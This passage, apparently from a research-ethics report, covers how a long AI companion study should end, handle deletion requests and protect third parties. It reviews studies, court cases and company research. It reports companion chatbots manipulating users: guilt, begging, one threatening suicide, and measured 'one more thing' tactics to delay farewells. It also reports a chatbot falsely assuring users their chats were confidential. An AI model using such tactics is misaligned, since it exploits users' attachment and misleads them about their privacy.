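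Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who ended the relationship themselves wrote about it with more sense of closure than people who had their companion changed or removed by a company. Those who chose to leave may have been more ready to do so, but there is a similar pattern in therapy. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (Kelly, Moore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which clients felt better prepared when they and the counsellor had agreed to finish than when the counsellor had decided alone.

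### Chatbots that argue with a goodbye

A companion may also make leaving harder by what it says. In Chen and Hiniker's study of sixteen people, participants described chatbots that coaxed them to keep talking and begged for love, and one that threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often companion apps try to keep users from leaving a conversation. A language model played the user in six popular apps, exchanging four messages with the companion and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used guilt, teasing hints or similar tactics to hold the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness chatbot called Flourish,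 never used these tactics, so a company can evidently build a companion without them.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion gave each person one of six replies. After a plain, kind farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When the companion said it had "one more thing" to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 0.2 after the plain farewell. When it pleaded that it existed only for them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

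Enjoyment didn't explain why people carried on, but curiosity helped to explain it after the "one more thing" reply. Anger led people to write more but didn't account for the extra time. Many people also replied out of politeness. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave.

These participants had known the chatbot for 15 minutes and were ending a single chat rather than a relationship. Staying an extra minute on one evening does little harm. The result is still a concern for the example study, because a participant who finds it rude to end a conversation may find it much harder to leave the study.

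Both versions of the study chatbot should therefore accept every goodbye, including an ordinary goodnight. The warmer one can say that it looks forward to tomorrow, but it shouldn't ask anyone to stay. The team can check this before enrolment by repeating the audit, though 200 test farewells would be too few, because even if none got a manipulative reply, the true rate of such replies could still be as high as 1.5%.

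On Flourish, 11.5% of real conversations contained a farewell. If each of the 2,000 participants had one conversation a day, that would mean:

2,000 × 11.5% = 230 farewells a day

230 × 1.5% ≈ 3 or 4 manipulative replies a day

With 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit would fall to about one such reply every four days.

### How the British trial ended

Every Friday, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how sad they felt that the week's conversations were finished. Reported sadness jumped in the final week, but this may be partly because the question had changed in meaning, rather than because participants had suddenly grown more attached. The conversations had resumed on Monday after each of the first three Fridays, but after the last one they were over for good.

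After participants had completed all other tasks, the researchers told them that the servers would be shut down. They could say goodbye to the AI or end the study at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. The choice therefore tested attachment without relying on participants to describe their feelings. The announcement came after the last sadness rating, so it can't have caused the jump in those ratings.

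Overall, 44%, or roughly 800 people, chose to say goodbye. Their average sadness rating was 65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 among those who left straight away. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to those two groups.

The half-strength warm version drew the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also drew a surprising number. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A likely reason is that they were polite and got a cold reply. A study chatbot's farewell should be kind but neutral about whether the person stays.

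#### Was the goodbye itself a burden?

The goodbye task probably upset some people. It told participants who were already sad about the AI that the AI was going to disappear, then asked them to choose how to part from it. The task measured attachment only because saying goodbye was hard for them. Afterwards, the researchers asked how the goodbye had changed participants' feelings about the AI, which isn't the same as asking how they were. The measurements ended with that session, so they can't show whether anybody was still upset the next week.

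However, anyone could decline, and some people may have been glad of the chance. Ending the study without a word could have been worse for them. The burden seems acceptable after at most 200 minutes of conversation.

Using a goodbye as a test would be harder to justify after three years. The example study should offer participants a goodbye as part of their care, pay them for their time, and phone them a week later. The shutdown message must also be true. If the company plans to keep and sell the model, telling participants that it is about to be shut down would be a cruel way to measure their feelings.

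Staff making those calls shouldn't rely on asking people whether they are upset. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, a 2026 paper, warns that people who expect to be judged may play down their distress. Questions about sleep, missed work and attempts to recreate the chatbot elsewhere may reveal more.

### What happens when companies take companions away

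Nobody has ended a three-year trial of this kind, so the best evidence about large losses comes from commercial products. Boles reports an analysis of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, the share of negative posts in its community rose from 13% to 38%. After ChatGPT moved to GPT-5 in August 2025, the share in ChatGPT's community rose from 20% to 33%. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

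OpenAI had advertised its update beforehand and Replika had not, but the warning may not explain the smaller rise after OpenAI's update. Replika sells intimacy and had just removed a form of it, which would probably have hurt users more even with notice.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 such events, including shutdowns and restrictions, and analysed the 19 that had enough Reddit data, using about 7 million posts and comments. Software labelled the posts for signs of distress. Right after an event, the odds that a post showed anxiety rose by about 10% on average. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 11%, though that estimate is less certain.

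Lonely posts increased more where companies did not offer practical help, such as an export, a period of access to the old version or a farewell. The difference in the odds of a lonely post was about 49% (plausible range 7% to 108%). At the rate it was shrinking, this difference would have disappeared in about ten days. The comparison is based on few cases, because companies offered such help in only 8 of the 30 events, and those companies may have differed from the rest in other ways.

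An update can feel like a loss to users even when the app still works. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) combined Reddit posts with 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. Participants found model updates and new restrictions more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. Many tried to recover the companion they knew by writing instructions for the new model or moving to another company's chatbot.

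These comparisons probably overstate how badly most study participants would react. People who post on companion forums tend to be heavy users, and most of those companies had never given them an end date. Participants in the example study would know theirs from the first day. However, knowing the date three years ahead may not prepare them for how they feel when it arrives.

### What do researchers owe people afterwards?

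Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, sponsors and researchers must arrange before a clinical trial begins for participants to keep getting any treatment that they still need and that the trial finds beneficial and reasonably safe. An ethics board can approve exceptions. Researchers must tell participants about the arrangements when asking for their consent.

The duty to plan ahead and tell participants applies well to AI companions. The duty to continue the treatment is less clear, because a person can badly want a chatbot that has done them no measurable good. In the British trial, people became sadder about stopping, but their health did not change. If the example study had the same result, the Declaration's test would not require the company to keep the warmer version running. The team would still have caused the attachment, so it would have a good reason to help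 people through the loss.

Participants can lose a device they depend on when nobody sets money aside for the end of a study. This happened to Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy whose experimental brain implant warned her when a seizure was likely. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have the implant removed against her wishes. A study of an AI companion also creates a dependence that only one company can support, although the companion needs no surgery and its user can find a replacement more easily than Leggett could. The example study's contract should therefore require the company to pay for the ending in advance, through an account that the university controls.

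Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children, depended on online services run by its maker, Embodied. When the company ran into financial trouble, videos of crying children saying goodbye spread on social media, according to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*. Cagiltay and colleagues point out in *Rip Moxie* that companies carefully design how people bond with such robots but give far less attention to how the bond ends. Embodied did support OpenMoxie, a project meant to preserve the robot's basic functions.

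When researchers lend a family a robot and collect it at the end of a project, they create a similar loss, but also leave an empty space in the living room. They could instead let the family keep the robot. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) describes how a retired children's robot can keep its place in family life after its intended use has ended. A chatbot's user has no object to keep, so they may value a copy of the conversations more. Children also have less say than adults over when such a relationship starts or stops, so their reactions are a poor guide to how adults who agreed to an end date will cope.

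### Four ways to end the example study

| Ending | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual reduction | Weeks of extra staffing, and a longer parting | Kelly and colleagues recommend it by analogy with therapy; no direct trial |
| Continued access | Keeping an old model running, safe and monitored | Kelly and colleagues prefer it to even a well-planned ending; effects over years unknown |
| Export of the companion's memory | Little money, but a very private file to protect | One of several kinds of help that Do and colleagues link to less loneliness; may prolong attempts to revive the companion |
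| Planned farewell | A little staff and participant time | A small experiment supports advance notice; nobody has tested a farewell after years |

Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day before barring them from it entirely. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that some users still called the change "absolute hell". Nobody can say whether the gradual reduction helped, because there was no comparison group that lost access all at once.

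The example study could gradually reduce the AI's warmth instead of participants' time with it. The steering vector in the British trial works at any strength, so a team using one could lower it a little each week until the warmer version matched the ordinary one. Participants could keep talking to the AI throughout. But they might feel a companion slowly growing distant, which could be worse than a sudden end, so the team would have to explain the change beforehand and let people move straight to the ordinary version.

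Continued access postpones the loss, but it extends an exposure whose effects nobody has studied beyond three years. It also requires someone to watch for emergencies after the research team has moved on. A board might allow it for six months if the results showed no harm and refuse it if they showed harm.

An exported conversation does not include the model that produced it. One person in the posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied kept loading old conversations and memories into a chatbot and watching the companion "glitch, and die again", which the person described as an addiction. This is no reason to refuse people a copy of their own conversations, but the team should warn them that another chatbot will not behave in the same way.

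Some experimental evidence supports giving participants advance notice. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *No Time to Say Goodbye*, ended 26 people's interactions with a companion either suddenly or after a warning. The warning reduced their sense of loss, most of all among those who felt closest to the companion. The finding about closeness is less certain, because dividing 26 people by both warning and closeness leaves only six or seven in each group. But giving a warning takes almost no effort, and leaving it out would be hard to defend.

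For the example study, a sensible plan would combine these. Everyone keeps the ordinary chatbot and its memory, and can have an export and a farewell. People with the warmer version choose whether to move to the ordinary one on a fixed date or over eight weeks. Those with no preference could consent to be randomly assigned to either schedule. This would produce the first good evidence on which is kinder. A clinician should help anyone at higher risk to choose, and staff should phone everyone who had the warmer version after a week, a month and three months.

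The team plans to reveal on 28 February 2030 which version of the chatbot each person had, and it shouldn't change anyone's chatbot on the same day. The study's main result should come from the December 2029 questionnaire, because by the end of February people's answers will reflect the prospect of losing the chatbot as well as the experience of having it.

### Paying people to finish

Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing weeks, and let them miss one session a week. The trial lasted four weeks, so a person who wanted to leave had little money at stake. Someone who left a three-year study that paid a bonus at the end could lose more.

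If the example study paid $25 for each of 12 questionnaires and $600 for finishing, a woman who wanted to leave after the tenth would give up $650. If the team spread the same $900 evenly, at $75 a questionnaire, she would give up only $150 for the two she hadn't filled in. The large bonus would put the most pressure to stay on people who are short of money, and it would add to the pressure from their attachment to the chatbot.

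Completion bonuses have a purpose, since a study that loses half its participants may have exposed all of them to risk without producing reliable results. The Food and Drug Administration advises that payment should build up as a study goes on, and accepts a small bonus for finishing if it doesn't push people to stay against their wishes. In the example study, payment should depend only on answering questions, so that someone who stops using the chatbot in the first month can earn as much as someone who talks to it every night.

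### How dropout can hide harm

Dropout in the British trial was low and didn't differ between the versions. That is a good result, but the comparison could still be unfair if people left different versions for different reasons.

Imagine that the warmer version in the example study doubles the number of people who get worse. People leave the ordinary version mostly out of boredom, while many leave the warmer one because it is upsetting them:

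| | Ordinary version | Warmer version |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Got worse | 100 | 200 |
| Stopped answering | 250 | 250 |
| Got worse, then stopped answering | 25 | 125 |
| Got worse among the 750 who stayed | 75 (10%) | 75 (10%) |

The team would see the same rates of dropout and harm in both groups, and might tell the company that the warmer version was safe. Attachment could also distort the results in the other direction, if people who were doing badly stayed because they couldn't face losing the chatbot while contented people left.

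Statistical adjustments can help only if earlier answers predict who will leave and how they will fare. Keeping in touch with people is better. The team should count those who give up the chatbot but still answer questionnaires in the group they started in; otherwise the comparison will cover only people who could tolerate their version. The team should also phone 100 people in each group, chosen at random from those who stopped answering. In this example, if everyone picked up, it would find about 10 who had got worse after the ordinary version and 50 after the warmer one.

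When participants enrol, the team should ask for permission to make one short call after they leave the study. Those who agree should still be free to decline the call. Some people will not answer, and those who feel worst may be the least willing to talk.

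## Can participants have their conversations deleted?

A participant who leaves the example study may agree to a last phone call and still want the team to delete what she told the chatbot. Suppose that on 6 March 2028 she told it that her sister had started drinking again and was hiding it from her employer. On 16 October 2028, in the study's twentieth month, she asks the university to delete the conversation.

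The team can erase most copies if it planned for deletion before anyone enrolled. It can't take back a dataset that other people have downloaded, and a court may forbid it to delete anything.

### Where the conversation has gone

The company stores the original messages in a log and backs up the log. The university receives a copy for research. Software scans the conversation for signs of danger and labels it, perhaps as "family conflict" or "high distress". These labels are derived data, which is any data computed from a participant's conversations.

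The chatbot's memory is derived data too. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues built the chatbot's memory from summaries. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one for each day's conversation, including facts about the person, their preferences and emotions, and any advice the chatbot had given. The system combined the daily summaries into weekly ones, and from the second day it also had a cumulative summary. If the example study's chatbot wrote a new cumulative summary every day, the sister's drinking could appear in 224 of them by 16 October, and deleting the original messages would not remove it from any of them.

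| Copy | Can the team delete it in month 20? | Cost to the research |
|---|---|---|
| Company log | Yes, if the contract obliges the company to do it | Nobody can check the original messages again |
| Backup | Not at once; the company overwrites old backups on a schedule, such as every 90 days | None |
| Chatbot memory | Yes, by rewriting the summaries without the conversation | The participant's chatbot changes partway through the experiment |
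| Research copy | Yes, while the team can still tell whose it is | Later analyses have slightly less data |
| Labels | Yes, if each one carries the participant's code | The same |
| Statistical results | Not once the team has published them | Unpublished results need recalculating |
| Shared dataset | From the official version, but not from other people's computers | Other scientists can't exactly repeat earlier analyses |
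| Trained model | Only by retraining or withdrawing it | Possibly very high |

Restoring a backup can undo a deletion. If a conversation is deleted in October and the company restores September's backup after its servers fail in November, the conversation will return. The company therefore needs to keep a list of deletions and repeat them after any restoration.

The participant should decide separately whether the chatbot keeps the conversation. She may want researchers to delete it but want the chatbot to remember what she said about her sister. Otherwise, the chatbot might make an inappropriate suggestion, such as inviting her sister out for a drink.

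Researchers often protect participants by replacing their names with codes and later destroying the list that links the two. Once the list is gone, the team can't tell which conversations to delete when a participant asks. In the example study, a university office outside the research team should hold the list for as long as the conversations exist.

Published averages can stay. An average over 1,000 people reveals almost nothing about one of them, and recalculating it for a small group can actually expose her. Suppose the team publishes an average loneliness score of 52 for ten people, then removes her and publishes an average of 50 for the other nine. Anyone can work out her score:

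(10 × 52) − (9 × 50) = 70

One deletion barely affects the results of a study of 2,000 people, but many deletions can hide harm, just as dropout can. If 100 of the 1,000 people with the warmer chatbot got worse, and 30 of those 100 had all their data deleted, the measured rate of harm would fall from 10% to 7.2%. The team should therefore ask whether it may keep a record of which version the person had and whether they got worse, without any of their words.

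### What the law lets her demand

American research rules give participants no right to have their data erased. Guidance that the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2010 allows researchers to keep and analyse data they collected before a participant withdrew, even if it identifies the participant, as long as the analysis fits the approved plan. Researchers may also agree to destroy the data. In trials that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, however, they must keep the data already collected, so that evidence of harm isn't lost when participants withdraw.

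That is a good reason to keep a depression score but a weak reason to keep an hour-long conversation about a participant's sister. An ethics board can require the team to offer deletion even though the law does not.

A participant may have a separate claim against the company under state privacy law. California lets consumers ask a business to delete their personal information, but it makes an exception for some published research if the consumer gave informed consent and deletion would seriously damage the research.

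Researchers who hold a Certificate of Confidentiality must refuse to give a court information that identifies a participant, unless the participant agrees. Research funded by the US National Institutes of Health gets a certificate automatically, and other teams can apply for one. Certificates don't override mandatory reporting laws, such as those covering child abuse. A certificate only restricts disclosure, so it wouldn't get a participant's conversations deleted. And because it covers information gathered for research, a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover the AI company's ordinary customer log.

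Participants in the European Union have stronger rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 17 lets people demand erasure in several situations, including when they withdraw the consent that was the legal basis for using their data. Universities often rely on a different legal basis, such as carrying out a task in the public interest. Consent to join the study is then an ethical requirement rather than the legal basis for holding the data, and a participant may have to object to the use of her data before she can demand erasure. An organisation normally has a month to respond and must usually pass the request on to anyone it gave the data to.

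Article 17 also has an exception for scientific research, which applies only where erasure would probably "render impossible or seriously impair" the research. Researchers who use it must have the safeguards in Article 89, such as collecting no more than they need and replacing names with codes where they can. A team with ten participants might show serious damage from losing one person's data, but the example study could not plausibly claim that its results depend on one evening's messages out of roughly 22 million.

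### Why removing her name isn't enough

Removing names rarely makes long, intimate conversations anonymous, but researchers and companies have a reason to call them anonymous anyway, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data.

Suppose the participant mentions that she is a dental nurse, that she lives in a particular small town and that she has twins. If one American adult in 1,000 has her job, one in 10,000 lives in her town and one in 50 has twins, and these facts are unrelated, the number of people who fit is:

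270 million × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/50 ≈ 0.5

She is probably the only one. The figures are invented, but three years of conversation would contain hundreds of such facts. A stranger would have to do some searching to identify her, but her sister, her former husband or a colleague might recognize her from a single paragraph.

*DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) quotes similar concerns from Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. Nguyen and colleagues lightly paraphrased the quotations in their study of overreliance to make the original messages harder to find by searching for an exact phrase, but rewording doesn't hide details that could together identify someone, such as their job, their town and the fact that they have twins.

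Nguyen and colleagues analysed 50,001 messages that people had originally donated to another research team. That team had surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI, and 167 of them agreed to donate their chats. Their consent covered later studies and the publication of excerpts. This is a sensible use of data that would be difficult to collect twice, but a donor who changes their mind now depends on the first team to pass the request on to later ones.

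Kirk and colleagues went further and put the data and code from their trial on GitHub, a public file-sharing website, so that others can check the work. For the example study, the team could publish the questionnaire scores that support its main results, after checking that they don't identify anyone, and keep the conversations on university computers. Approved outsiders could run analyses there without taking a copy away. This would be slower for them, but if a participant's conversations were deleted in month 20, no outsider would still have a copy.

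### Can a trained model forget?

Training a model on a conversation changes the model, but running the conversation through a finished model, as Nguyen and colleagues did to label messages, does not. Training slightly adjusts the model's billions of numbers in response to each example, and afterwards nobody can identify which of them hold one participant's conversation. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove an example's influence anyway.

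The surest way to remove a participant's conversation from a trained model is to retrain the model without it, starting from a version that was never trained on it. Engineers can reduce the computation this takes by dividing the participants into, say, 20 groups of 100 and training a separate model on each group. A deletion request then requires retraining only one model. But each model learns from a twentieth of the data, so it will probably perform worse.

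Approximate unlearning is much cheaper. Engineers adjust the finished model until it behaves as though it had never seen the example. But a model can stop repeating information it still retains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, studied unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. After unlearning, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, as companies often do to save money, the figure rose to 83%.

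Even after complete retraining, deleted text can be recovered if somebody has kept the old model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, extracted deleted text by comparing models from before and after retraining. In some tests, this doubled the success rate of extraction. The risk resembles the one with the two loneliness averages, since comparing both versions helps reveal what was removed.

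Differential privacy limits the problem in advance. Engineers add random noise during training so that no single example can influence the model much. Apart from a tiny allowance for failure, the guarantee is:

chance of any result with the example ≤ e^ε × chance of that result without it

A smaller ε gives more privacy. Google reported an ε of 2 for VaultGemma, a language model it trained this way and released in 2025. That value allows the chance of a result to differ by a factor of up to about 7.4. Google also said the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

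VaultGemma's guarantee covers a passage of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words, rather than everything one person wrote. At ten messages a day of the length Nguyen and colleagues studied, a participant's three years of conversation would come to about 320,000 words. That would fill more than 400 passages, and the guarantee would be far weaker for the person as a whole than for each passage.

A team can therefore promise that a retrained model did not learn from a conversation, if it also removed the summaries and other copies from the training data. It can't promise this about a model it has only adjusted, or about old versions that other people hold. The example study doesn't need to train a model to find out whether warmth harms people, so the contract should forbid training on participants' conversations.

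### When a court says keep everything

A lawsuit that did not involve most of OpenAI's users forced the company to stop honouring ordinary deletions in 2025. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023. In May 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, a court ordered OpenAI to keep all its chat logs so that the newspaper could investigate its claims. The order covered consumer ChatGPT and content that other software sent to OpenAI's models, but not the versions of ChatGPT for large businesses and universities, or customers whose contracts said that OpenAI would store nothing.

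OpenAI's general duty to preserve ChatGPT conversations ended on 26 September 2025. *OpenAI, News Plaintiffs Reach Agreement Ending ChatGPT Output Preservation* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that this followed an agreement with the news organisations suing OpenAI. Some of the chats stayed in storage. In October, OpenAI (2025) said it would keep limited data from April to September 2025, accessible only to a small legal and security team. It was no longer required to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a separate sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed.

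Such an order can affect researchers who aren't involved in the case. The British trial ran from April to June 2025, and Kirk and colleagues used an OpenAI model to summarise conversations. Whether OpenAI had to keep copies of them would depend on the kind of account the team used. A board should ask for a list of every outside company that will receive participants' words, and for contracts that prohibit those companies from storing any of them.

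Orders to preserve evidence can sometimes help participants. If the warmer chatbot encouraged somebody to kill himself, his family would need the conversations to prove it, and the company might prefer to delete them. But such orders also mean that neither the company nor the university can be sure of keeping a promise to delete conversations "permanently, on request."

### When the company is sold

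Character.AI, whose users appear in several studies of AI companions, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its business up for auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the consumer platform, with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. A judge in Delaware is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

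The deal includes users' chats. Character.AI says it isn't selling them to a data broker, and that they will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and histories. This is reasonable, since many users would be upset to lose a companion because its maker ran out of money. The company also says the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or any data associated with them. But that may not protect a 19-year-old who told a chatbot about self-harm at 16 and still has the same account.

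The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected before the auction. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the proposed sale covered more than 21 million US accounts and included location-related data and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. A user who had deleted an embarrassing message might still have a risk score based on it.

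The terms before the auction offered users little protection. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November, when its offer was $10 million. The contract called for a court order allowing the chats to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's assurances about consent and age checks would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments beyond that point. The judge can still add conditions. The court has ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to the North Carolina attorney general's account in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

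Smalley reports that a filing by the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy office, quotes the chatbot telling people that it was a "safe, confidential space" and would share nothing without their permission. But the privacy policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if the company was sold. The example study's chatbot should answer questions about privacy with fixed wording that the ethics board has approved, because participants will probably ask the chatbot before they look for the consent form.

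The models are also being sold, and they may contain traces of users' conversations. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI "retroactively" used people's data to fine-tune its model, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The court has not ruled on the allegation.

A contract can forbid the company in the example study from transferring research conversations to a buyer, but if the company goes bankrupt, it can ask a court to release it from the contract. It is safer for the company to hold very little data. It could send each day's conversations to the university, keep only what the chatbot needs to remember, and delete the original messages after 30 days. The university could also be sued or hacked, but its data is much less likely to be sold in a bankruptcy.

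### Friends and relatives who never agreed

The sister in the conversation of 6 March didn't join the study. Researchers now have an account of her drinking from someone who was worried and perhaps angry, and she can't correct it. If each of the 2,000 participants described ten people in this way, the team would have information about 20,000 people who had never seen a consent form.

American regulators have dealt before with a study that asked participants about their relatives. In the late 1990s, a father in Virginia opened a questionnaire that Virginia Commonwealth University had sent to his adult daughter for a study of twins, and found questions about his own health, including depression. He complained that nobody had asked his permission. Regulators concluded that the university's ethics board should have considered whether relatives were research subjects too, and the university had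 to suspend much of its research for a time.

The Common Rule's definition of a human subject can include someone the researchers never meet, so the sister may qualify. But asking for her consent would be worse than not asking, because a letter from the university would reveal to her that the participant uses an AI companion and has been discussing her with it. If someone else opened the letter, they might also learn that the sister drinks.

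It is better to make sure the team isn't studying her. Software can replace the names of other people, their employers and their addresses before a conversation reaches the researchers. It will miss some, so staff should check a sample. The researchers should not build profiles of people who appear in conversations or try to find them, and publications should leave out stories that a relative would recognise.

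If the sister finds out and asks for deletion, her request conflicts with the participant's wish to keep her own account of her life. In the EU, the sister also has data protection rights. The team can usually satisfy both by removing whatever identifies the sister and keeping what the participant said about her own feelings. If the team can't separate the two, it should delete the passage from the research copy, since the team can do the study without it, but the participant can keep her own copy.

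### Wording for an honest promise

A consent form for the example study could put it like this:

> You can ask us to delete any or all of your conversations until 28 February 2035, when we will delete everyone's. You don't have to give a reason, and you can stay in the study. Within 30 days of your request, the university and the company will delete the messages, our software's labels and any summaries that researchers hold. Backup copies will take up to 90 days to disappear. We will ask you separately whether you want the chatbot to forget the conversation too. We can't take your information out of published results or undo what a clinician did after reading a message. If you agree, we will keep a record of which chatbot you had and whether you got worse during the study, without your name or your words. We will not train AI models on your conversations. Other researchers may study them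 on our computers but may not take copies. Removing your name does not make a conversation anonymous, because someone who knows you might still recognise you. Our software also removes the names of people you talk about, but it will miss some. A court could order us or the company to keep conversations that you have asked us to delete. We would refuse to hand over anything that identifies you, and the law should support us, but it may not protect the company's copy. If the company is sold or goes bankrupt, a court might let the new owner have the messages it still holds. We will tell you about any such court order, sale or bankruptcy unless the law forbids it.

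## How do AI companies study their own users, and who could oversee them?

An AI company can run software over conversations its users have already had, usually without asking them, or it can recruit volunteers and ask for their consent. Most of the people whose conversations appear in this research never saw a research consent form. Ethics boards mostly review the studies that recruit volunteers.

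### Analysing conversations without asking

OpenAI used both methods in the same project. Alongside its four-week trial with MIT, it analysed more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Phang and colleagues wrote 25 classifiers, each an instruction for a language model to answer one question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot used a pet name like "honey" or whether the user seemed to depend on it for emotional support. No employee read the conversations, and the team kept only the labels. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written with MIT, gives the number of interactions analysed as "nearly 40 million". That may be a count of labels, since the full paper reports about 36 million labels.

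The team also followed individuals. Each day it identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode and tracked them for the rest of the study. About 6,000 of these heavy users spoke mainly English, and the team analysed their conversations over three months. It linked the labels to each person's internal account number so it could see whether their signs of attachment were growing. In a pop-up survey, the team asked users whether they considered ChatGPT a friend and whether they would be upset to lose it. It linked these answers to account numbers too, and compared about 400 people's answers with the labels.

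WCG, a commercial ethics board, approved the trial, and its participants explicitly agreed to let researchers analyse their individual data. Phang and colleagues mention neither step for the ordinary users, but say the study of those users followed OpenAI's data policy. Users could ignore the survey, but the researchers describe no way to opt out of the conversation analysis. They also don't say whether the pop-up explained that OpenAI would link people's answers to their conversations.

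The risk to these users was low, because nobody changed their chatbot or read their messages. But the team included several thousand people in a three-month study of emotional dependence without asking them. An ethics board would probably have asked what the team would do if the labels suggested that someone was getting steadily worse, and the paper describes no plan for that.

Phang and colleagues set a stricter rule for experiments. They believe a company should tell its users about any experiment on their emotional well-being and include only those who agree to take part. The law doesn't usually require this of a private company, so the commitment is worth having. But the rule wouldn't cover an update that made ChatGPT warmer for everybody, because that isn't an experiment.

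Anthropic's method reveals less about each person. Its tool, first called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, has the company's chatbot, Claude, read a sample of conversations and answer a question about each one, leaving out identifying details. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from the tool, software then groups similar answers and removes small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. A language model scores the summary of each remaining group from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge in *Clio* (2024) that several of these safeguards could fail together, and that a summary could expose something sensitive about a community without identifying any member.

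Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) applied the tool to about 4.5 million conversations. It found that 2.9% were emotional or personal, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), the conversations came from 13 days in April 2025. Three people checked some of Claude's labels by hand, but they read only conversations that users had chosen to share, for example by sending feedback. Anthropic names no ethics board for the study and describes no consent or opt-out for the main sample.

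Anthropic did not follow individual users, which it says makes emotional dependency difficult to study. OpenAI could look for growing attachment only because it linked three months of labels to individual accounts. Not following individuals protects users better, but it makes the harm that long-term studies look for harder to detect. Asking users for permission would resolve much of this conflict. OpenAI had already shown thousands of users a pop-up, and it could have used it to ask whether it could follow their conversations.

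### Asking volunteers

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports on a five-week Microsoft study that 149 people completed in the summer of 2024. The researchers assigned 89 of them to talk about personal matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day. Suggested activities included trying to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. The other 60 used AI as they normally would. The team deliberately recruited lonely people and people with mental health conditions, and 57% of those assigned a chatbot reported a mental health condition.

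Microsoft Research's own ethics board reviewed the study. The board is registered with the federal office that enforces the Common Rule, but registration doesn't make it independent of the company. Participants gave explicit consent, and the researchers reminded them several times that staff could read every conversation and that they should leave out identifying details.

The two companies also paid people differently. OpenAI and MIT offered $100 for completing their trial, and 981 of 2,539 recruits did so. Microsoft paid people for each part they finished, even if they later left, and lost about a quarter of them. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the OpenAI trial also excluded people who missed too many daily tasks, but they give little support to the idea that a company must withhold payment to keep people in a study.

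By the end of Microsoft's study, 36 of the 89 people agreed that they felt attached to their chatbot. One wrote, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night." People given a chatbot also disagreed less strongly that AI had worsened their mental health, averaging 1.57 against 1.22 in the other group on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Most people evidently disagreed, but a few may have needed help.

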